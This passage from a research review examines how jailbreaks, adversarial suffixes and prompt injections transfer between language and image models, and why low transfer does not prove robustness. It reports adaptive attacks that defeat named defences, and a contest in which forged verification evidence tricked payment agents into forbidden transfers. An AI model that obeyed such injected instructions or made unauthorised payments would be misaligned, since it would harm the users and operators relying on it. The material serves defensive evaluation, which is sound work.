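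The more informative half of the proof shows that an attack on representations can fail on a model that behaves identically to the source. The half about data is true almost by definition, because two networks with the same output for every input must fail on the same inputs. Real models behave differently, and the proof doesn't show how often text attacks will transfer between them.

To test the idea on language models, the researchers replaced the text of an attack with 80 lists of numbers, fed straight into the model ahead of the request. These lists needn't correspond to any words, so a search can adjust them freely. The eight models tested were in three groups, and models in the same group had representations of the same length so that the lists would fit. The researchers attacked each model five times. The attacks increased harmful answers from the model they were built on by varying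 amounts, but mostly had no effect on the other models in its group. The researchers compare this result with the text suffixes of Zou and colleagues, which did transfer, but those came from a different search and different models, so text attacks on the same eight models would have been a better comparison.

In the next, more convincing experiment, the researchers made 13 versions of one Llama model with 3 billion parameters by training it further on three datasets and saving copies along the way. Attacks on one version's representations now transferred consistently to the others, and many worked as well on the target as on the source. The representations of any two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

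They also tried text attacks on vision-language models, which had resisted image attacks. Suffixes optimized on two of these models succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time on 14 others. There was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built on the same language model. An attack that acts on shared input evidently isn't guaranteed to transfer.

Image attacks are hard to classify under this theory. Every model also receives a picture file in the same form, and changed pixels often fool several image classifiers, so by the logic of the proof, image jailbreaks should count as attacks on data. Gupta and colleagues count them as attacks on representations, because each vision-language model uses its own connector to turn a picture into numbers for its language model. That may be right, but it makes the distinction harder to apply in advance. Their later version, *Understanding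 Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, puts more weight on whether representations align, which researchers can at least measure.

One experiment supports the claim about connectors. When the researchers skipped the connector and directly optimized the numbers it would have passed to the language model, the attacks transferred. This is also evidence against the idea that too much freedom in the search fully explains poor transfer, since a search over those numbers has plenty of freedom too.

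### The luck of a training run

Two models can share a design, a dataset and a safety procedure and still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues used their 150 one-billion-parameter models to measure how much of this difference is due to chance. Pairs from the same pretraining run (the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text) differed only in the order of their safety training examples. The correlations in the table are corrected for noise.

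| | Same pretraining run | Separate runs, same data | Separate runs, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of failure rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Second model's failure rate on the prompts that work best on the first, relative to the first model's | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
| A template that leads another by 10 to 20 points on one model is behind on the second | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

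A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and the second row shows this more concretely. The researchers took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another run on the same data. That model failed only about 7% less often than the first. An attacker looking for prompts that work will usually do nearly as well with either model.

The ranking of the attacks is much less stable. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Some of this instability comes from small samples, since each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts, and even models from the same run disagreed a third of the time. Separate pretraining runs account for the drop from 67% to 27%.

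Chang and colleagues then repeated one pretraining run twice on their own computers, with the same starting parameters and the same data in the same order. The new models' correlation with the original was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for separate runs on that dataset. It should have been almost perfect if the starting parameters, data and data order determined which jailbreaks work. The two repeats, run on the same hardware, reached only 0.851 with each other. Tiny numerical differences during training seem to be enough to give a model different weaknesses.

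These weaknesses are distinctive enough to identify a model's origins. Using only failure rates, the researchers correctly matched each of 75 models to the other model from its pretraining run. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still matched 98% correctly.

The data has more influence on how often a model fails than on which prompts make it fail. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in average failure rates between models (95% interval: 12% to 70%). The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the safety training for 19%.

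The main results don't seem to depend on one judge or one safety dataset. The difference between pairs from the same run and pairs from separate runs barely changed when the researchers replaced the safety data, and it remained when they labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. It also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. But today's leading models are far larger, and all 150 models studied share one basic design and training procedure, so the 0.779 for different data isn't an estimate for models from different companies.

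### Where the explanations fit together

Two models' representations can be similar in two senses, and this distinction helps to reconcile the studies. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change the distances between prompts, so Angell and colleagues' neighbour lists would be the same for two models whose representations differ only by a rotation. The attacks on representations that Gupta and colleagues tested, however, require the values in the representations to match. Some independently developed models scored as high as 0.99 on a measure of overall structure, even though the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.05. Such models could be vulnerable to many of the same text jailbreaks but not to attacks developed on each other's representations.

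The suffix results are also compatible with this explanation. An attack that pushes the source model strongly away from refusal works well on that model, and the same text would have a similar effect on a target model with similar representations. That study covers only one pair of models, which is not enough to confirm the explanation.

The ICLR paper and the 150-model study are harder to reconcile. The ICLR paper attributes transfer to shared representations rather than incidental flaws, but Chang and colleagues found that some flaws are incidental to one training run. When they removed the average effects of each template and each request, the advantage of sharing a run grew. So models from separate runs seem to be similar mostly in which templates are potent and which requests are easy, and less similar in which combinations work. Both papers could still be right if training runs that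 produce more similar representations also produce more similar weaknesses. Applying the neighbour measure to Chang and colleagues' models, whose weights are public, would test this directly.

Much of the other evidence is correlational, such as the link between neighbour lists and transfer across the 20 models. The experiments that changed a supposed cause are more informative, but each has a limitation. Training on a target's harmless answers raised transfer, but it changed more than similarity. Attacks transferred between 13 versions fine-tuned from one Llama model, but those versions differ from independently developed models in many ways besides how well their representations align. Repeating a pretraining run gives the cleanest result because so little else changed. It shows that chance alters which jailbreaks work, but not what inside the model is responsible.

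## Why low transfer does not show robustness

A developer who tries other models' jailbreaks on a new model M, and sees nearly all of them fail, may reason like this:

1. Attacks that break other models fail on M.
2. If M had exploitable weaknesses, those attacks would find them.
3. So M is robust.

A transfer test can establish only that the transferred attacks fail on the target model. Concluding that the model is robust requires assuming that those attacks would succeed if it were not, and this assumption can be false for several reasons. The model may have weaknesses that the attacks don't test. The attacks may be fitted so closely to their source model that they fail on every other model. There may be too few of them to reveal a weakness that rarely shows. And nobody has adapted them to the target model, which a determined attacker would do.

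### The same zero for opposite models

Suppose two models, A and B, are tested on the same 1,000 inputs. A fails on 100 of them and B fails on a different 100, so they share no failures. A third model, C, fails on none of them, so it shares no failures with A either.

A transfer test runs the 100 inputs that break A on models B and C. The transfer rate is 0% for both, although 100 of the original 1,000 inputs break B and none break C. The test can't distinguish B from C because it uses only inputs that break A, and all of B's failures are among the other 900.

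This exact case would almost never occur by chance. Two models that each fail independently on 10% of 1,000 inputs would share about ten failures, and they would share none in only about one test in 70,000. But a low transfer rate can mislead even when some failures overlap. If B failed on two of the 100 inputs A fails on and on 98 others, the transfer rate would be 2%, but B would still fail on 10% of the full set.

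Running all 1,000 inputs on every model would reveal B's weakness. It wouldn't show whether C is robust, because C could pass all of them and still fail on a new input written to attack it.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A robust model must resist adversarial inputs found on other models. This follows from the definition of robustness, since attackers are permitted to use such inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that any defence that makes a network robust must stop attacks from transferring to it. Otherwise, an attacker could easily find adversarial inputs on an unprotected network and reuse them on the protected one.

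A high transfer rate shows that a model is not robust, but a low rate does not show that it is, because the most effective attack against it may not be among those transferred from other models.

Defensive distillation trains one network normally, then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the probabilities the first assigns to each label. In earlier tests, this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, with or without the defence.

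Several of the earlier attacks had failed because of rounding. The defence made the network's internal scores for each label roughly 100 times as large, which pushed its probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradients to zero. An attack that follows gradients then had nothing to follow, even though images that fooled the network still existed. (These attacks had run on the defended network itself, so even a direct attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness.)

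The researchers also broke the distilled network by transfer. Their attack has a setting for how confidently the source network must assign the wrong label. Nearly all attacks transferred between two ordinary networks that read handwritten digits once this setting reached about 20, but transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% only at 40. A tester who stopped at 20 would have concluded that distillation gave some protection, when the attack only needed to be stronger.

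Carlini and Wagner ask developers of defences both to attack the protected network directly with a powerful method and to show that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an unprotected network don't transfer to it.

### Weaknesses that borrowed attacks miss

Real models can behave much like A and B. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary image classifiers with ones hardened by training on adversarial examples. In the main experiments, an attack could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range.

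In a test on 500 images, attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 network fooled that network every time, but they fooled a hardened version with the same architecture only 0.4% of the time. The same attack method succeeded 32.2% of the time when run directly on the hardened version. Attacks made on the ordinary network with six other methods, all designed to transfer better, fooled the hardened one only 0.6% to 2.2% of the time.

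The researchers then tested a system that answers questions about pictures. They kept its language model fixed and swapped only the encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers. CLIP is an ordinary encoder, and the other three are hardened:

| Source of the attack | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
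| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Attacks made for CLIP almost never worked on the hardened encoders. Attacks made for one hardened encoder worked on other hardened encoders 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, and attacks made for SimCLIP did nearly as well on FARE as attacks made for FARE itself. A tester who used only CLIP as a source would have missed the weakness that FARE and SimCLIP share.

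Wang and colleagues think this happens because hardening leads networks to depend on the same parts of a picture. An attack on an ordinary network may rely on pixels that hardened networks mostly ignore. Their evidence is that the gradients of hardened networks tend to highlight the same regions, while those of ordinary networks don't. This is a correlation, and attacks transferred between hardened networks only 5.8% of the time on average.

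The choice of source mattered even more for purifiers, which clean up a picture before it reaches an ordinary classifier. With a purifier called ContrastDiff in place, the classifier misclassified 4.6% of pictures without any attack. Attacks made on the unprotected classifier raised this only to 5.0%, so the purifier appeared to block them almost completely. But attacks made through a different purifier raised it to 58.0%. Across all eight purifiers, the average error rate was about 16% with attacks made on the unprotected classifier and 79% with attacks made through the other purifier. All of these systems used the same classifier behind the purifier, which probably helped the attacks transfer.

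These results show that a target can resist nearly every attack from one source and still fail often on attacks from another. They come from image models, so hardened language models may not share weaknesses in the same way.

Sometimes attacks work only on the models they were made on, as with the image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues. Nearly all of the models in that study would have passed a transfer test using images made on the others, yet each one broke under direct attack. A tester can detect this problem by including control models known to break easily. If the attacks also fail on the controls, their failure on the model being tested is not evidence that the model is robust.

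### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose all the borrowed attacks do come from a relevant source, and none of them works in 200 tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 200 tries without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1.5%, so the true rate could still be 1% or 0.5%. Contestants in the prompt-injection competition broke Claude Opus 4.5 at a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a tester has a 37% chance of seeing no success in 200 tries, while an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has a 99% chance of at least one, since $1-0.995^{1000} \approx 0.993$. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 tries without a success.

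The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, but attacks built from a few templates aren't. If 200 inputs came from ten templates, and all inputs from one template succeeded or failed together, the tester would have only ten independent tries, and the upper limit would be 26%. Likewise, the attacker won't get a 99% chance of success by sending a thousand minor variations of one weak attack. But an attacker can learn from each failure, so later tries may be better than earlier ones.

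Failed attacks put an upper bound on the success rate only for the kind of attack that the tester sampled. Two hundred failures of automatically optimized suffixes bound the success rate of similar suffixes, but not that of instructions that a person writes and hides in a web page.

Even for one kind of attack, the limit on the average success rate does not show robustness, which depends on the best attack. If 1% of the attacks in a large collection always break M and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1%, and 200 randomly chosen attacks will all fail about 13% of the time. But anyone who finds one of the effective attacks can use it to break M every time.

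### Attacks adapted to the defence

Many published tests of defences are effectively transfer tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice of testing defences against fixed sets of known jailbreaks and prompt injections. Those attacks worked on an earlier model, and nobody has adapted them to the defence under test.

The researchers attacked 12 defences with methods that they adapted to each one. They used several kinds of automated search and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12:

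| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats trusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
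| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a hidden test instruction still works | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the same agent | 95% |

For some of these defences, the results can be compared directly with those of fixed attacks. A benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on the same benchmark. The attack on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defence worked, and still succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge.

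The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tasks and attacks for different defences. They also assumed an attacker with a large computing budget, and their search against the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which a deployed product might hide. An attacker with fewer resources could do worse. But a defence may not be robust even if a capable automated search fails to break it. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

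He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. They tested seven defences against prompt injection and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack on each. With a small Qwen model behind the defences, that rate averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With a Llama model, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed one.

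The two averages come from different sets of cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40 vulnerable ones, because the full set would have cost too much. Some of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 would show how much.

PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against the fixed attacks in this study, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached success rates of 71% to 96% against the same three defences. The two teams used different models and settings, but a defence that stops half of one team's adaptive attacks may stop fewer of another's. The same caution applies to the defence that He and colleagues propose. Six adaptive attacks succeeded against it at average rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. With 40 cases per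 attack, that would be seven and nine successes in 240 tries.

### Attacking the target directly

A direct attack can distinguish a model that resists attacks from one that only resists attacks made for other models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested open-weight models with both direct and transferred attacks. They used the suffix search that Zou and colleagues developed, and measured how much each suffix increased the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answered.

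*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), the published version of the study, calls transfer among its 13 models "poor and inconsistent". Six of the models, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had safety training based on preferences, which teaches a model to favour the better of several responses. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco models transferred to some of the others, but left the average rate of harmful answers unchanged on three of the preference-trained models.

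Either a resistant model or a fragile one could have produced that zero, so Meade and colleagues also optimized suffixes directly on the preference-trained models. These mostly failed too. On Llama2-13B-Chat, three suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of four percentage points. Two of the three had no effect on any request, so the third must have worked on three of the 25. These models therefore resisted the search itself as well as suffixes made for other models.

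(Suffixes that barely work on their own source are of little use in a transfer test. Meade and colleagues also tried the suffixes from the preference-trained models on other models, where they seldom worked. This can't show much about those targets.)

Other models had learned to refuse by imitating examples of safe answers. Meade and colleagues trained three such models themselves, in addition to the 13, starting from the version of Llama2-7B without safety training. Without an attack, the three gave harmful answers to between 0.2% and 4.8% of harmful questions, not much worse than two of the preference-trained models, at 0% and 1.0%. But under direct attack, all three began to give harmful answers within the first few steps of the search. One of them had been trained on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat and learned to refuse harmful questions as that model does, but it did not gain that model's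 resistance to attack.

Transferred suffixes also worked better on several of the models trained by imitation, so transfer and direct attacks gave broadly similar results in this study. The test without any attack was the misleading one. The hardened ResNet-50 is a clearer example of a model whose vulnerability transferred attacks failed to reveal.

The direct test also had limits, because Meade and colleagues used one search method and stopped each run after 24 hours. They describe the preference-trained models as "extremely hard to jailbreak", but in Alotaibi and Ahmed's later study of safeguards, prompts from a different search jailbroke Llama-2-7b-chat on 42% of requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, but Meade and colleagues probably measured resistance to the suffix search more than to jailbreaks in general.

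### A defence designed to stop transfer

Developers can also lower transfer on purpose, which makes a direct test more important. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) trained models, without adversarial inputs, to represent harmful requests differently from another model. They theorized that attacks transfer because models represent such requests alike. They tried 2,000 suffixes from 20 source models on each of five defended models. At most 1.1% worked, and none worked on Vicuna or Phi-3. On Mistral, the rate fell from 36% to about 1%.

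Training of this kind could make a model unusual without making it hard to break, because it might only replace the model's weaknesses with ones that attacks developed on other models don't exploit. Wertheizer and colleagues tested for this by running five attack methods on each defended model, with full access to its parameters and 100 requests per test. Compared with the undefended models, the success rate fell in 21 of the 25 combinations of method and model and didn't rise in any. Four of the drops were four percentage points or less and could easily be chance, but others were large, including a 74-point drop for one method on Mistral.

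The defence therefore did more than block transferred suffixes, but it left some large weaknesses. An attack that adjusts the numerical form of the prompt instead of its words still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models, including Phi-3, which had resisted every transferred suffix. This attack requires the model's parameters, so it wouldn't matter for a product that accepts only text. But a method that uses ordinary text succeeded 42% of the time on the defended Llama-3, compared with 50% before the defence and 1.1% for transferred suffixes.

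Suffixes optimized directly on the defended Llama-3 worked only 1% of the time. The low transfer rate was therefore a fairly accurate indication of the model's robustness to suffixes, but not of its robustness to the other text attack.

Wertheizer and colleagues call their direct tests adaptive because they optimized the attacks on the defended models. But the attacks they describe are existing methods, and they don't report redesigning any to defeat this defence. Results for Circuit Breakers, a defence they tested for comparison, suggest that redesigning an attack can matter. In their tests on Llama-3 with Circuit Breakers, no suffix worked, whether transferred from another model or optimized on the defended one. Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attack to Circuit Breakers, succeeded every time.

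The two teams may not have tested equivalent versions of the defence. In Wertheizer and colleagues' tests, Llama-3 with Circuit Breakers answered 77% of harmless requests with incoherent text, and it may be hard to jailbreak because it rarely produces anything useful. On Mistral, where the defence garbled 22% of harmless answers, 1.0% of borrowed suffixes and 2% of direct ones worked. Despite this uncertainty, a defence that stops both borrowed suffixes and a standard direct search may still fail completely against an attack designed for it.

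### When low transfer is good evidence

Low transfer is still some evidence of robustness. Robust models will nearly always show low transfer, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many fragile models would show it too. Suppose that 20% of models like M are robust. If half of the fragile ones would show low transfer, finding it in M raises the probability that M is robust from 20% to 33%. If only 5% of them would, the probability rises to 83%.

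A tester can make it harder for fragile models to pass. Judging by the image study, the most important step is to take attacks from models that resemble the target, including models with similar defences. Each attack should work again when the tester reruns it on its source model, and it should already have broken several other models. Control models known to be fragile should fail the same test. Using several attack methods also helps, as does including attacks too recent to have been in the target's training data.

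The pooled attacks from the prompt-injection competition met several of these conditions, and models ranked in roughly the same order on them as on the contestants' direct attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a low failure rate on both measures, Kimi K2 was in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was high on both. But while Gemini failed most often under direct attack, Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier failed on more of the pooled attacks than it did.

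Wang and colleagues' figures for four hardened classifiers show a similar pattern. The table gives each classifier's failure rate under direct attack and its average failure rate on attacks from the other three:

| Hardened classifier | Direct attack | Attacks from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 7.1% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 9.8% |

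The classifiers rank in nearly the same order in both columns, except for one pair that nearly tied under direct attack. But they failed four to eight times as often under direct attack as under transfer. With suitable source models, a transfer test may therefore show which models are more resistant but badly underestimate how often each one can be made to fail.

Transfer tests also measure how well a model is protected against people who reuse existing attacks. This protection is useful because many attackers lack the skill or patience to develop their own attacks, and a model that resists every attack in circulation will stop most of them. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past every detector they tested. The protection lasts only until someone attacks the model directly and publishes what worked,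 since anyone can then reuse it.

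## What transfer results say about hidden models, backup models and common causes

People also use transfer results to make decisions about more than one model. A tester who can't look inside a commercial model may try to predict its failures from those of an open one. A company may choose a backup model because it seldom fails on the same inputs as the first. Researchers who find that several models share failures may infer that a single flaw causes them.

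### Predicting failures of a closed model

A transfer rate is an average over many inputs. If 30% of attacks found on an open model have broken a closed one, a tester with 200 new attacks of the same kind can expect about 60 to work, but can't tell from the rate which ones will.

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) studied this problem with image classifiers. They trained a network to read handwritten digits and made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images, all of which fooled it. They then tried the altered images on 100 other networks that differed from the first only in their random starting parameters. On average, an altered image fooled 8% of these networks. Most fooled few or none, and very few fooled 80% or more.

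In another experiment, on small colour photographs, the researchers ran the same attack with the same settings on two source networks and tested the resulting images on 100 targets. Matching images had the same outcome 80% of the time, but mostly because neither fooled the target. When the researchers excluded images that had fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. They concluded that an attacker without the target's parameters can't predict whether a particular attack will work. Someone trying to get past airport face recognition would therefore avoid relying on transfer, because even a 20% chance of failure is too high for them.

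The experiments do not support a conclusion that strong. The attack produced a different altered image on each source network, whereas an attacker rehearsing in a lab would try the same image on several networks. The search also kept images close to the point where the source network changes its answer, and Carlini and Wagner had found that attacks with a wider margin transfer much better. In the digit experiment, the original image was a useful predictor of transfer. Transfer rates varied far more between original images than between altered versions of the same image, so some originals were plainly better choices.

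In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) made attacks on one model, tried them on several others and ranked them by how well they worked. Choosing the top-ranked attacks raised the success rate from about 20% to nearly the highest rate possible with the available attacks. The researchers agree that no one can be certain whether a single input will transfer, but an attacker who can choose among many inputs doesn't need certainty.

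For language models, the push away from refusal that Ball and colleagues measured and the source-model scores in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* can also help rank attacks. A good ranking can still give poor predictions about single inputs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate jailbreaks would break a closed model, and a rule based on open models selects 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the other 950. Only about 30% of the selected jailbreaks would work. That is about six times the success rate of choosing at random, but most of the rule's predictions of success would be wrong.

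Transfer to closed models is harder to predict because a tester can't compare their internal representations with those of an open model. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, instead used the probabilities that some companies return with a model's answers. They gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how each model's confidence changed. For a typical pair of one open and one closed model, the open model's confidence explained 67% of the variation in the closed model's confidence. But when sentences were removed, the changes in the open model's confidence explained only 40% of the variation in the closed model's changes.

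An adversarial input is also a change to the text, so the 40% is probably the better guide to attacks, although the study used only ordinary questions. Some of the 67% comes from both models answering correctly. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the figure was 66% over all questions, but 42% and 35% within the two groups when the researchers split the questions by their answer.

A closed product may also include filters around the model. *JailBound* found the lowest transfer rates on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and intermediate rates on Google's Gemini models, and lists such safeguards as a possible reason. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to turn their filters off for the prompt-injection competition. One test of a closed model can therefore include its filters while another test of the same model leaves them out.

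Claims of transfer to a more capable model sometimes rest on very little evidence. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) searched automatically for prompts that made Llama 3.1 8B fail, then tried 15 of them on Llama 3.3 70B. According to the abstract, the attacks transfer, which suggests that they exploit general patterns of behaviour. The evidence is a "preliminary manual review" in which "a substantial fraction" of the prompts worked, but the paper gives no count. Even with a count, 15 prompts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If nine had worked, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 32% to 84%.

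The 70B model was also an odd choice of target, because it had generated many of the attacks and was one of the three judges that confirmed them. Some of the test items are questionable too. One requires both a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation, which many models would get wrong without any attack. Running the original items on the 70B model would show how many of its failures the attacks caused.

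### Choosing a second model

Recall that two models with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ both fail on a share

$$p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With failure rates of 10% and a phi of 0.3, this is 1% plus 0.3 times 9%, or 3.7%. If the failures were independent, it would be 1%. How much this matters depends on how the company uses the second model:

| Use of the second model | What the attacker needs | Success if independent | Success if phi is 0.3 |
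|---|---|---|---|
| It must approve what the first model does | Both models fail | 1% | 3.7% |
| It replaces the first after an attack has worked | The second fails on that same attack | 10% | 37% |
| The attacker may choose either model | At least one fails | 19% | 16.3% |

In the last case, low overlap makes the company less safe, because each model adds weaknesses that the other lacks.

Buying models from two companies doesn't ensure low overlap in their failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on the same base models. It recommends measuring the overlap and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. It also cites a study of software written by language models, in which combining models gave less than half the reliability gain expected if the models failed independently.

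*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* suggests a way to look for dissimilar models using harmless answers. The researchers measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts in pairs, since answers with similar sequences of characters compress better together. They also measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks, beyond what the models' error rates and tempting wrong options would produce.

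This excess agreement averaged 0.167 (out of a maximum of 1) for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote most differently, so even very different pairs agreed more than chance would predict. The relationship was modest (a rank correlation of about −0.22 after controls) and may not hold for attacks.

The formula also assumes that inputs are chosen without regard to the models' weaknesses. If 37 of 1,000 inputs break both models, an attacker who finds one of the 37 can send it every time, and even if none of the 1,000 breaks both, the attacker can search for a new input that does.

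Research on images shows that attacking several models together can work even when ordinary transfer is poor. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong label almost never transferred with that label under existing methods, but a large proportion did when the researchers built them against several networks together. The image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues optimized against eight models at once broke all eight. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) notes that it can be enough to attack only the member of a group whose adversarial examples transfer best to the rest.

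To find out whether a second model adds protection against a determined attacker, a tester has to attack the combined system, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with their layered safeguards.

### Fourteen payment agents

The most recent evidence on switching models comes from a contest in which people tried to trick an AI agent at a simulated bank into making forbidden payments. The contest ran from March to August 2026, with a $6,500 prize pool. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 of the attacks on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, from eight companies. Each replay used either the attacker's final message alone or the full sequence of messages.

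The contest had five levels with different payment policies. At the three middle levels, the agent was allowed to pay only one or three approved recipients, and an attack succeeded if money went to anyone else. A program checked the payment record, so the result didn't depend on a judge model.

Of 76,842 runs at these levels, 140 ended in a forbidden payment. The table shows how many models each of the 2,809 attacks broke:

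| Models broken | Attacks, final message only | Attacks, full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,799 | 2,736 |
| 1 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 0 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

No attack broke more than five models. Uchibeke concludes that a company switching models to escape a known attack would probably succeed, but would gain no general protection.

The counts support the first half of this. With the full sequence, an attack that broke one model had about a 9% chance of breaking another given model. Each attack ran only once per model in each form, so some of the misses may have been due to chance.

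Though low, 9% is more than 25 times the 0.35% average success rate of full-sequence runs, so the models' failures overlapped far more than chance would predict. One kind of attack seems to account for nearly all of the excess. In 103 attempts, the attacker's messages included forged evidence that the recipient had already passed a check. These attempts produced 111 of the 130 full-sequence successes, across seven models. They succeeded in 7.7% of their runs, which is close to 9%, so once we know that an attack is of this kind, knowing that it broke one model only slightly helps predict whether it will break another.

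The second half of Uchibeke's conclusion is plausible, but the replay doesn't test it. Almost all the attacks date from one week in March, and nobody adapted them to the 14 models. Five of the models made no forbidden payments at these levels, and switching to one of them might provide some general protection.

But those zeros are weak evidence. All 140 successes came from 24 of the 790 sessions, and 67 came from a single session, so a different group of contestants could have produced quite different results. By the same calculation as for a run of failed attacks, a model with no failures in 790 independent sessions could still fail in up to about 0.4% of such sessions.

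Uchibeke's preferred protection is a program that compares each payment with the policy before it goes through. With this check, none of 69,297 runs at the middle levels ended in a forbidden payment, while 25,370 included a permitted one. Uchibeke has a conflict of interest, having founded the company that develops the check, but has released the data and the analysis code. The design also comes close to guaranteeing the result, because the program refuses any recipient who isn't on the approved list. A message that deceives the model has no effect on the check, which ignores the conversation, but a second model reading the same conversation could be deceived too.

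### Inferring a common cause

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that nearly identical attacks broke nine models by exploiting something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. They may be right, but shared failures can also come from chance, hard or faulty test items, a shared judge, or attackers copying one another.

Any estimate of chance overlap has to allow for some items being harder than others. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models often failed on the same inputs, especially unusual ones. This can happen even if the programs share no mistake. Comparing two models only on items that other models fail about equally often would separate difficulty from a shared weakness.

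Faulty test items can cause many shared failures. At the top level of the payment contest, the agent had no permission to pay anyone, but it was instructed to call the payment tool and told that a guard would intercept the call. With the full sequence of messages, 386 of 853 attacks broke at least one model, and 13 attacks broke thirteen models. The test's instructions were the common cause of these failures.

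The definition of failure matters just as much. At the level below, 809 of 1,293 final messages led all 14 models to make a payment, but all of those payments went to the approved recipient, as the policy allowed. If every payment counted as a failure, the attacks would seem to transfer almost perfectly.

Scoring the same responses with a second judge can expose the first judge's errors. When Uchibeke had two judge models read the transcripts, one caught 99.1% of the confirmed forbidden payments and the other caught 64.4%. Two judges can also make the same mistakes, so it is better to check the outcome directly where possible, or to have people review a sample.

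Copying is harder to rule out in a public contest, where participants can adjust an attack for each model. Copying alone can't explain why such similar texts worked on nine models, but it can make an attack look more universal than it is. To check for this, a tester could run one unchanged text several times on all nine. Counting successes by participant instead of by attack would keep one persistent person from dominating the results.

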